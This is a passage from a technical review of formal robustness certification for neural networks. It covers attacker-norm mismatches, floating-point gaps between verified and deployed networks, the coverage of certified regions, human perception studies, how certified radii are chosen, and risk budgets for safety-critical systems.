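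Tampering can be just as hard to detect. Suppose a detector's only input is the strength of a radar echo, from 0 to 1, and it reports "obstacle" at 0.5 or above and "clear" below that. The true echo is 0.6, but someone interferes with the signal and the detector receives 0.3. It reports "clear", and a verifier certifies this answer at a radius of 0.15 because every value from 0.15 to 0.45 also gives "clear".

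Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict this one. They conclude that if a model answers only when it can certify its answer at radius ε, none of the inputs it answers is an adversarial example. Their proof assumes that the attacker can move an input by at most ε. The attacker in the radar example violated this assumption by moving the signal by 0.3. An attacker limited to 0.15 could have produced a signal of 0.3 only from an echo between 0.15 and 0.45. The detector would have reported "clear" for that echo too, so the interference would not have changed its answer.

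The two theorems are therefore compatible, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the model's answer stays the same when the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius. The disagreement is over whether anyone operating a real system knows that the attacker will stay within it. Even if they do, the model may have been wrong about the original input.

Before deployment, developers have labelled test images, so they can check for wrong answers and measure certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, provided that the attacker stays within ε and that such small changes never alter the true class. The best CIFAR-10 model described earlier has a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent at 36/255, so its accuracy on similar images should stay at about that level or above under any attack within that radius.

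Once the system is running, nobody supplies the correct labels, and a certificate for a wrong answer looks like any other. Such certificates can be common. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network at almost the same radius, 0.141. Its figures imply that about 46 per cent of the test images received a certificate but only 36 per cent were both certified and correctly classified, so more than one certificate in five was for a wrong answer. This was a weak model, and more accurate ones have fewer wrong answers to certify. The model with 81.7 per cent certified accuracy misclassifies only 7.3 per cent of unaltered images, so at most that share can be certified and wrong.

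Attackers often stop just after the answer changes, so a small radius can suggest a tampered input, but Cullen and colleagues consider this a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. In their view, a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for an operator. They also point out that an attacker can use certificates to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, and recommend that only trusted people have access to the certificates.

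### When the attacker uses another norm

The second theorem concerns an attacker whose changes are small in a different norm from the certified one. Suppose a model has a certificate with radius r_p in the ℓp norm, and d is the number of values in the input. In the ℓq norm, the certificate rules out a change of class only up to

r_q = r_p × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. For a certificate in the ℓ2 norm and an attacker who works in the ℓ∞ norm, p is 2 and 1/q is 0, so the factor is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then covers uniform changes only up to about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. The same radius allows much larger changes when they affect fewer values:

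| Number of values changed equally | Largest change covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| 3,072 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

If an attacker changes every value by three levels, the altered image is 0.65 away from the original in the ℓ2 norm, which puts it outside the certified region, although few people would notice the difference. Conversely, a certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009 does not cover a change of 0.01 to a single value, which is well within the ℓ2 certificate.

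The theorem shows only that the certificate no longer excludes an attack beyond r_q, not that one exists. Cullen and colleagues go further, writing that an attacker who can switch norms can negate any certificate. But by their own formula, the guarantee shrinks by a known factor, so an engineer who knows the attacker's norm can ask for a larger radius to compensate. For example, to cover uniform changes of three levels, the ℓ2 radius would have to be at least 0.65.

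For some changes, no practical radius is large enough. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips every value between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is √3072, or about 55, more than a hundred times the certified radius, yet the picture still shows the same stripes. Mangal and colleagues reply that researchers can specify such changes separately. For rotation, they can limit the angle instead of the pixel differences and check the result by adapting methods developed for ℓp norms. An ordinary ℓp certificate does not include this protection, so an engineer who wants it has to specify it.

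### The verified network and the deployed network

A certificate may also fail to apply to the program that is running. Many verifiers check an idealised network that does not round its results. Real computers do round, which makes the order of operations matter. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 10.4 and rounds to 10 both times. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, the total is 10.8, which rounds to 11.

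Real computers keep far more digits, but a neural network performs many additions. Their order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once. Two machines can therefore run the same network on the same input and produce slightly different scores.

Rounding can make even a very simple property fail. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, discuss SoftSign, a function used in some networks, which divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls when x rises. In the common 32-bit format, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that the exact function is monotonic would therefore not hold for the program.

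Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be right about the idealised network but wrong about the deployed one. They tested leading verifiers on networks designed to expose the difference, and none was reliable for every deployment. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because its proof would still be about the idealised network.

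These specially designed networks show that the gap exists, but not how often it matters in ordinary ones. Murray investigated three image classifiers that nobody had manipulated. Rounding produced false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search around the certified test images found no violations. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests rounding is a minor risk for such models. Murray also showed that someone who controls a network's weights can cause false certificates at the standard radii, so a buyer who does not trust the supplier has more reason to worry.

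Murray's own certifier allows for rounding. The usual Lipschitz check requires the gap between the top two scores to be greater than L × ε, where L limits how fast the gap can change. The new check is

gap > L × ε + E,

where E is an upper limit on the effect of rounding anywhere in the region. If the gap is 0.40 and L × ε is 0.36, the usual check succeeds, but with an E of 0.05 the new one fails.

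The stricter check lowered certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent, but by more than half on CIFAR-10, from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent. Measuring the model's rounding errors before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52 per cent. These results are for 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, which are common on some specialised chips, the certifier could not certify any inputs. Murray's theory also assumes standard rounding rules and does not yet cover every kind of hardware.

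As a remedy, Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifying the actual program or proving that guarantees about the idealised network also hold for the program. Both require an exact account of what the program computes, which the ONNX format for exchanging networks does not supply. Its documentation describes convolution, the central operation in many image classifiers, in one sentence without a mathematical definition.

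Tools for verifying the program directly are not ready either. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools reached a correct verdict on 11 per cent and an incorrect one on 3 per cent. Until such tools improve, a certificate should state the number format and the machine it assumes, because changing either can invalidate the proof.

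### Whether a partial guarantee is worth having

Defenders first reply that, even with these limits, a certificate rules out every attack within its radius. Mangal and colleagues regard ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A model has a fault if an invisible change to the pixels changes its output. Mangal and colleagues also doubt that anyone can formalise the broader idea that two images mean the same thing. A second model could measure the similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once.

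Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they argue that a certificate can change how people behave. If a supplier advertises it as proof of resilience, the buyer may stop monitoring the model or postpone other defences, which could make the whole system less safe. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, where companies can be tempted to advertise a formal guarantee while disclosing little about its terms.

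A second reply is that this would be a failure of communication, and that the people developing certificates are not responsible for it. On this view, certification is still research for technical users, and clearer explanations can wait until there are products. Cullen and colleagues answer that technical users also need to know the limits, and that people without technical training will eventually rely on what researchers write now. They want every certificate presented as a limited assurance that depends on a particular kind of attack, radius and data.

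Proponents of this view offer little evidence for the harm they predict. They don't describe a case in which an organisation dropped a safeguard because it had a certificate, though there may have been few opportunities for this to happen, since Mangal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that certified defences were not in wide use. But the theorems show that the misunderstanding would be serious, and correcting the descriptions takes little work compared with developing a new method.

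### What Cullen and colleagues propose

They want researchers to start with the application and treat a certificate as one piece of evidence in a larger risk assessment. An organisation might combine it with fixed rules, automatic screening and human checks. For example, a system could send any input without a certificate to a person, as Mangal and colleagues also describe. Such a system needs a fast certifier, which favours Lipschitz methods, and a plan for frequent refusals, because an attacker can deliberately cause certification to fail.

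Developers would decide which attacks they expect before choosing the norm, and could combine several certificates to cover more of them. Because results on MNIST or CIFAR-10 may not carry over, they would test the model on data from its intended use and explain what a given radius means for that data. Other researchers are relaxing the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, limits how often certification fails across the expected inputs.

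Cullen and colleagues also ask for fairer comparisons of the computing resources each method needs. A company can spread the runs that randomized smoothing requires over many processors, while methods that track ranges of values through the network may need only one pass but a great deal of memory. Which is easier to run depends on the company's equipment, and papers rarely report enough for a buyer to judge. They recommend shared, open code that outsiders can audit, like the code OpenDP provides for differential privacy.

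They give no worked example of an organisation using certificates this way. They explain that academic researchers rarely have access to companies' risk procedures, and that a test inside one company might reveal little about another.

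## Whether the specified input region covers the inputs a model will meet

A certificate gives no guarantee outside its input region, so its value in use depends on which inputs the region contains. Most specifications for images and text use small regions around known samples. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) defends this choice by arguing that test images are valid inputs, so images close to them are presumably reasonable too. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* calls such specifications overfitted because they cover only inputs close to those the developers already have.

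### How much of the input space the regions fill

The original region for the braking controller is 0.2 wide in each of two directions, so it fills 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. A region with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is also 0.2 wide in each direction, and it fills at most

0.2^784 ≈ 10^−548

of the space. The regions around all 60,000 training images together fill less than 10^−543. A larger radius barely helps, since one region with a radius of 0.4 still fills at most 10^−76.

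These numbers are weak evidence against a specification, because nearly every point in the space is an image of random static that no camera or scanner will ever produce, and a specification loses nothing by leaving it out. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) measures coverage by volume, as the share of randomly drawn inputs that fall in a verified part of the region. This makes sense for the braking controller, where every pair of numbers could describe a real situation. For images, volume can also overstate coverage, because a large region may contain no real images. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) certified 200 large regions around noise images for each data set, and none of them contained a training or test image.

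### Counting new inputs instead

A better measure is the share of new, realistic inputs that fall inside the regions. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) calculated this share for sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human. A program converts each sentence into a point defined by 30 numbers, and the specification covers a region around each of 3,400 points. They then generated 144,500 variants of the sentences, with spelling mistakes, missing words or a different tense, and counted how many fell inside the regions.

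| Regions | Share of the space filled | Regions proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with a radius of 0.005 | 5 × 10^−53 | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Cubes with a radius of 0.05 | 5 × 10^−23 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Boxes around reworded sentences | 6 × 10^−23 | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| One box around all the sentences | 1 × 10^−6 | 0% | 50.9% |

A region's volume is a very poor guide to how many new sentences it contains. The large box is about 10^16 times the size of all the reworded-sentence boxes together, yet it contains only three percentage points more of the new sentences. The table also shows why a high rate of successful proofs can be worthless. The smallest cubes are easy to verify because there is almost nothing in them.

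The figure of 47.7 per cent counts every box, whether or not the verifier could prove anything about it. A slower, complete verifier raised the share of proved boxes from 1.8 to 11.7 per cent, and special training raised the best result on this data set to 45.9 per cent. The "new" sentences are variants of the old ones, produced partly by the same kinds of rewording that define the boxes, so questions that real users typed might fall inside less often. On MNIST, the same measure gives 0 per cent for pixel regions around training images, compared with 84 per cent for the activation pattern of the digit 1.

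Defenders of small regions can reasonably treat the regions around test images as a sample, just as pollsters question 1,000 voters to learn about millions. If a model is certified and correct at 80 per cent of 1,000 test images, it should be certifiable and correct at 80 per cent of future images, give or take 2.5 points, even if none of them lies inside a region around a test image. With a fast method, the operator can also compute a new certificate around each image as it arrives.

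This reply answers the complaint about empty regions, but it turns the guarantee about future images into a statistical estimate, which holds only if those images come from the same source as the test images. A detector tested on photographs from California may do much worse on photographs from a Norwegian winter. Even if a certificate is computed for an image when it arrives, the certified answer may be wrong.

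### The data manifold

Cordeiro and colleagues call the distribution of inputs that a model will encounter in operation the data manifold. In geometry, a manifold is a surface, such as a curved sheet of paper. Handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness and size, so researchers picture them as a thin, curved sheet in 784-dimensional space. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only inputs on the manifold, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere.

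This is difficult to write as a precondition. A formula for "an image of a handwritten digit" would have to accept every way of writing a 7 and reject scribbles that merely resemble one. Anyone who had such a formula for each digit would already have a digit recogniser and would not need to train one.

Researchers can train a second model to recognise typical inputs. *VeriFlow* (2024) adds such a model, trained on the data distribution, to the verification problem. This makes the counterexamples more useful because they are images that the classifier labels reasonably but with too much confidence. The proof then depends on the second model, which may be wrong about rare inputs.

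The right region also depends on whether an attacker is choosing the inputs. An attacker looks for images that would never arise naturally, so a region limited to the manifold would exclude the inputs that local robustness is meant to cover. Small regions around samples are a sensible way to describe what an attacker can do to an image, but they are much less suited to describing what a camera will see next year.

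### Whether nearby images look alike

Even against an attacker, the regions are useful only if a small distance means a small visible change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this in three online studies with 399 people. One group labelled unaltered images, another saw versions altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw versions altered to fool both. Within each study, the two kinds of alteration were about equally large in the chosen norm. The ℓ0 norm in the table counts the pixels that change.

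| Size of the alteration | Participants | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to fool the network | Correct, altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: between 4 and 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A region with one of these radii therefore contains some altered images that people read correctly and others that they do not, and the norm does not distinguish between them.

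The distances are large compared with the radii used in today's certificates. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is more than 40 times 36/255, a radius at which researchers commonly report certified accuracy. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. The study used only two networks and two data sets, and a member of the team edited the MNIST images by hand.

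Small radii have the opposite fault of leaving out harmless changes, such as the shifted stripes described earlier. Sharif and colleagues give two examples in which slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 photographs are at least 15.8 from the originals in the ℓ2 norm, more than 100 times the usual certified radius. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes both faults and concludes that no single norm explains how people judge similarity.

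Later research has looked for a better distance, with mixed results. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which neither pixel norms nor three alternatives, including one based on a deep network, matched human perception. It also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a distance calculated from a network's internal activations for two images did much better, correlating at 0.94 with how visible people found the change. Mangal and colleagues worried that an attacker might fool such a measure too, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) supports this by showing that changes too small to see can often reverse its results.

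### When the certificate guarantees the wrong answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter the right answer but not the model's, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. For each of 100 MNIST test images, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, after allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then moved the test image towards that digit as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

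Forty people labelled the altered images. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on the same new digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, 21 per cent of the program's images and 26 per cent of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones did.

The researchers then tested the images on a model with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at a radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, as expected from its certificates, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the handmade images, they matched 12 per cent of the time. The proof behind the certificates is correct, but if a person can turn a 3 into a 5 without leaving the certified region, the certificate guarantees that the model will still classify the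 image as a 3.

At 0.4, certified accuracy is therefore no longer a lower limit on accuracy under attack. Training for robustness can also make a model worse on such images. Only about 21 of the program's images at a radius of 0.3 had changed people's answers. On this small sample, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33 per cent of the images, while one trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern across models trained at a range of radii. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

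They also prove that there is no easy repair. With a distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image perfectly, by choosing the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original classification task.

Together, the MNIST results leave a very narrow range of suitable radii. At a radius of 0.2, the regions around training images contain no test images, but by 0.3 people read at least a fifth of the deliberately altered digits differently.

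For photographs, most specified regions are still too small to cause this problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 that reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had to withstand changes of only 1/255. At radii this small, the stronger objection is that the regions leave out too many inputs.

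### Regions built from real changes

Researchers can avoid both faults by defining a region through a change that happens in the world. Fog is a good example because it has a simple approximate formula. If fog has brightness A and lets through a fraction t of the light from the scene, a pixel with brightness x becomes

x′ = A + t × (x − A).

At t = 1 there is no fog, and at t = 0 only fog is visible. Take three pixels from a photograph of a pedestrian, with A = 0.8:

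| | Clear (t = 1) | Foggy (t = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Road | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sky | 0.9 | 0.85 |

An ℓ∞ region around the clear photograph would need a radius of 0.3 to include the foggy one. A region that large would also include an image in which the coat and the road both have a brightness of 0.5, so the pedestrian is invisible, and no model could be right about every image in the region. Fog at t = 0.5 only halves the contrast between coat and road, from 0.4 to 0.2.

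To encode the fog region, the engineers add a layer in front of the network, as in the earlier brightness example. Its only input is t, and it calculates the pixels as 0.8 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.2t and 0.8 + 0.1t. If the network's first output is the score for "pedestrian" and its second is the score for "no pedestrian", the search for a counterexample takes three lines after the declarations:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
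(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

A full photograph needs no more lines than this, because the extra pixels go into the added layer. The limits on t could come from experiments on how much fog people tolerate.

Rotation is harder because it moves light from one pixel to another. A 1-degree rotation shifts the picture by about a quarter of a pixel at a point 14 pixels from the centre of an MNIST image, and a 10-degree rotation shifts it by almost two and a half pixels. If engineers gave each pixel one lower and one upper bound for the full 10 degrees, many pixels near the edge of a stroke could be anything from black to white. They can instead divide the range into steps of 0.1 degrees, calculate bounds for each step and run the verifier 100 times. If every run succeeds, the property holds for every angle in the range. If one fails, the model may violate the property or the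 bounds may still be too loose.

For text, the boxes around reworded sentences follow the same idea. They are about the same size as the cubes with a radius of 0.05, yet they contain more new sentences and are easier to verify. But a poor rewording can make a box include sentences it shouldn't. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human, so a box that includes it requires a wrong answer.

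Every such region is only as realistic as its formula. The fog formula above treats the whole scene as equally far away, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than close ones. To correct this, the engineers would need the distance to the object shown in each pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. They would also need to consider headlights, wet lenses and other effects that come with fog. Even a perfect formula would only produce foggy versions of streets that somebody had already photographed.

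### From operating conditions to input ranges

The limits on a change such as fog should come from the conditions in which the system will work. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that EASA calls them the operational domain and uses "operational design domain" more narrowly, for the ranges and distributions of the parameters for which the model itself is designed. EASA wants developers to trace the model's parameters back to the system's where possible, but doesn't prescribe a method.

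For the braking controller, engineers could do this by hand. Suppose a = 1 stands for a closing speed of 40 metres per second and b = 1 for a distance of 100 metres. The car will drive only in cities, where no vehicle exceeds 14 metres per second.

1. Two vehicles meeting head-on close at up to 28 metres per second.
2. The speed sensor may be wrong by 2 metres per second, so the reading can reach 30.
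3. Dividing by 40 gives a range for a of 0 to 0.75.
4. If the system must handle obstacles from 5 to 100 metres away and the distance sensor may be wrong by 1 metre, b ranges from 0.04 to 1.

The original braking region covers about 6 per cent of this area, so the engineers can see how much they have left to specify.

The same approach works for fog if the operating conditions include a minimum visibility. Meteorologists can define visibility V as the distance at which only 5 per cent of the light still gets through. For an object at distance d, this gives

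t = 0.05^(d/V).

With a visibility of 200 metres and a pedestrian 50 metres away, t is about 0.47, which means slightly thicker fog than in the example. With the pedestrian 100 metres away, t is 0.22. The same sentence in the operating conditions therefore gives different ranges for different photographs.

In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Werner and colleagues propose a general process in which developers first describe the users and intended use, then the operating conditions, then each component's task, and finally the model's input ranges. The researchers applied it to a collision-avoidance system that, like ACAS Xu, uses neural networks to compress its table of advice, and they report a more detailed result than earlier attempts for the same use.

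The translation fails for a camera because, as before, no range of pixel values corresponds to "city streets". Even the braking controller has no input for rain. Rain makes the distance sensor less accurate, so engineers have to include it as a larger sensor error. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railways, lists specifiability and the representativeness of data among seven main challenges for certification.

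Ranges also leave out how likely different inputs are. They allow every combination of values, including a closing speed of 30 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, which the car should rarely reach if it has been braking properly. A requirement that begins "for every input" applies equally to a situation that occurs once in ten years and one that occurs daily, even if the developers know how often each occurs.

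### Comparing failures with certified regions

Laboratory studies cannot show how much these gaps matter. Sharif, Tramèr, Casadio and their colleagues all created their altered inputs, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Measuring that would require data from models in use. The developer would store every certified region before deployment. The operator would then record the inputs on which the model fails, along with a random sample of all inputs, and check which of them fall inside those regions.

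The random sample is essential. Suppose a detector processes a million images, 1 per cent of which fall inside certified regions, and makes 500 mistakes. If the certificates made no difference, about five of those mistakes should fall inside. Finding none would be good evidence that the model is more reliable there, but all 500 mistakes would still come from the other 99 per cent of images. If no images fell inside, the absence of mistakes there would not be evidence of reliability.

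A failure inside a region would mean either that the deployed program differs from the one the verifier checked or that the region includes an image with a different right answer, as in the MNIST experiments. Failures just outside a fog range would suggest that the range is too narrow, and failures on clear days would suggest that the developers specified the wrong change.

For certificates computed around each new image, the operator would instead compare error rates between images that have a certificate and images that don't. Attacks are harder to study this way because they may be rare and the victim may not notice them. Comparing error rates would be easiest for models with a few sensor inputs, since checking whether a reading lies inside a box only requires comparing each input with its lower and upper limits.

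## Whether a threshold can be justified

Engineers who have chosen the right kind of input region still have to decide how large to make it, how far the output may vary and how often the model may fail. A verifier accepts any number, so it can't justify the threshold they choose. Some thresholds are based on measurements, others on custom or the limits of the tools.

### Where the customary radii come from

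Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based one radius on the precision of digital images. Many files store each brightness value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier should not react to a change that the camera or the file would discard, if the classes are well separated. In one example, they fooled the GoogLeNet network with an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network rescaled the image.

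For MNIST they used a radius of 0.25. Nearly every pixel is either ink (1) or paper (0), so they reasoned that a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and noted that people read such images without difficulty. The same reasoning requires a radius below 0.5, because at 0.5 every pixel can move to 0.5, which turns all ten digits into the same grey square. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but on preprocessed images, so that figure is not comparable with radii on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

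In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect which images look alike, and called for research on better measures of similarity. They also invited others to attack their networks in a public challenge, which probably helped make these radii standard.

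On MNIST, 0.3 was also about the largest radius at which their training method worked. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the network failed at every radius above 0.3, and attributes this to the visible distortion. Other methods can handle larger radii, as the model certified at 0.4 shows, but people already misread some of the altered digits at 0.3.

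Later researchers mostly reused these values. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its data sets, "similar to all previous works". For a set of greyscale tissue images it uses 3/255, to keep the changes invisible and avoid changing the correct label.

Customary thresholds also vary. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10 as common. Its ℓ2 radii, 2.8 and 0.87, match the distance from the centre of those ℓ∞ regions to a corner (0.1 × √784 and 4/255 × √3072). Its radii in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up all the changes, are twice the ℓ2 radii. An ℓ1 radius of 5.6 allows only 56 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels to change by 0.1, whereas the ℓ∞ radius allows all of them to.

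*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) explains its limits on CIFAR-10 by stating that changes become visible above 16/255 and that people no longer recognise the class above 30/255. It illustrates both limits with example images. The 30/255 limit looks too high, since Tramèr and colleagues cite changes of 25/255 that reliably fool people. The experiments on human performance described earlier are a better basis for such limits.

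A customary radius lets researchers compare their methods with earlier ones. It does not follow that a car maker should use the same radius.

### Radii chosen to suit verifiers

Researchers who compare verifiers choose radii that give problems of suitable difficulty. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes its radii from the paper on an earlier verifier, DeepPoly, with six values for each kind of network:

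| Data set and network | Radii | In brightness levels (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.005 to 0.03 | 1.3 to 7.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.02 to 0.12 | 5.1 to 30.6 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.0002 to 0.0012 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.002 to 0.012 | 0.5 to 3.1 |

On one large MNIST network, these radii did not show clear differences between the methods, so the researchers raised them to between 0.12 and 0.22. The largest radius used for handwritten digits therefore varies from 0.03 to 0.22 across networks, although the digits and the people who read them are the same.

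Seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 radii are smaller than 1/255, the smallest brightness change an 8-bit file can record. The regions they define therefore contain no stored image other than the original. These regions may still be useful for comparing verifiers, but a certificate for one is of almost no use to someone with an 8-bit camera.

### Sensor errors and the distance between classes

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about precision works for any sensor with a known error. In the braking example, the speed sensor may be wrong by 2 metres per second on a scale of 40, and the distance sensor by 1 metre on a scale of 100. The input a can therefore be wrong by 0.05 and b by 0.01. Since the command is 2a − b whenever that is positive, it can be wrong by at most

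2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11.

This gives the engineers a region and an output tolerance that they can defend. A single ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 would be harder to justify, because it would also require the controller to tolerate a distance error of 5 metres. Whether an error of 0.11 in the braking command is acceptable depends on how much it lengthens the stopping distance, which they can measure on a test track. The percentages in the benchmarks for bearing life and aircraft loads would need similar support before anyone used them in a real requirement.

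For an 8-bit camera, precision alone justifies a radius of about 1/255, an eighth of the usual value for CIFAR-10. Cameras also produce noise, especially in poor light. Engineers can measure it by photographing the same scene repeatedly, and may find that they need a larger radius at night.

The distance between classes can set an upper limit on the radius, but it cannot show how much robustness an application needs. The two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so regions around test images cannot overlap at any radius below 0.165. At the usual radius of 0.3, some regions do overlap, and if the images at their centers have different labels, no model can satisfy both requirements. The limit also depends on how many images the researchers have collected, since a new image can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it.

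### A risk budget

Safety engineers often start by deciding how much harm to accept, then divide that amount among the parts of a system. Suppose a braking system may cause at most one hazard per 10^7 hours of driving. Its camera network makes ten decisions an hour about whether a pedestrian is ahead, and a radar backup catches 99 per cent of the pedestrians the network misses.

1. One hazard per 10^7 hours is 10^−7 per hour.
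2. At ten decisions an hour, the limit is 10^−8 hazards per decision.
3. Only one miss in 100 gets past the backup, so the network may miss a pedestrian with a probability of 10^−6 per decision.

To support this figure by testing, the engineers need enough tests to make it unlikely that a worse network would pass. A network with miss probability p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 10^−6, this probability falls to 5 per cent at about 3 million tests. If the network passes all of them, the engineers can claim a miss probability below 10^−6 with 95 per cent confidence. One car would need 300,000 hours of driving, or about 34 years, to make that many decisions, and 1,000 cars would need 300 hours each. A single miss would raise the required number of tests to about 4.7 million.

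The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tests come from the same conditions as later use, in the same proportions.
- They are independent. A thousand video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to a thousand.
- Someone can tell reliably whether the network was right each time.
- The network does not change. After retraining, the count starts again.
- Every miss that gets past the backup counts as a hazard, and nothing else uses up the budget. If false alarms can cause crashes too, the allowance for misses has to be smaller.
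- The backup catches 99 per cent of the cases that the network actually misses.

The last assumption is easy to get wrong because the same conditions can affect both sensors. A backup that catches 99 per cent of all pedestrians might catch only 90 per cent of those the camera misses. The network's limit would then be 10^−7 per decision, and the engineers would need 30 million tests.

### Why the budget does not give a radius

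To convert 10^−6 into a perturbation radius ε for a verifier, the engineers have to know how often input changes of each size occur. This is because 10^−6 is a probability over all the decisions the network makes in use, while ε is a distance between two inputs.

This is possible for a single sensor. Suppose that the speed sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and that the engineers allow a probability of 10^−6 that an error falls outside the certified region. An error exceeds 2 metres per second about once in 22 readings, so a region that covers only errors up to that size would be far too small. An error exceeds 4.9 metres per second about once in a million readings, which gives a radius of 0.12 on the scale of a. If the sensor could never be wrong by more than 2 metres per second, a radius of 0.05 would be enough to meet the same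 limit. Checking that the normal distribution holds for such rare errors would take millions of readings.

For images, engineers would need two figures. If a certificate guarantees the right answer for every change up to ε, then

probability of a wrong answer ≤ share of images without a correct certificate + probability of a change larger than ε.

The best CIFAR-10 model described earlier has a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent at 36/255, so the first term is 18.3 per cent. The model may classify many of the remaining images correctly, but the certificates do not prove that it does. Even if larger changes never occurred, the limit would be more than 100,000 times the budget. The second term is usually unknown, because nobody has a distribution for every change that weather, dirt and lighting can cause. If there is an attacker, the second term may not exist, because the attacker chooses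 the change and can choose a different one after learning about the defence.

### Average risk under attack

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate how often a particular attack succeeds at a fixed radius. They define adversarial risk as the probability that a model classifies an image correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They consider the highest risk over a range of attack settings, such as the number of steps, because an attacker can adjust these settings.

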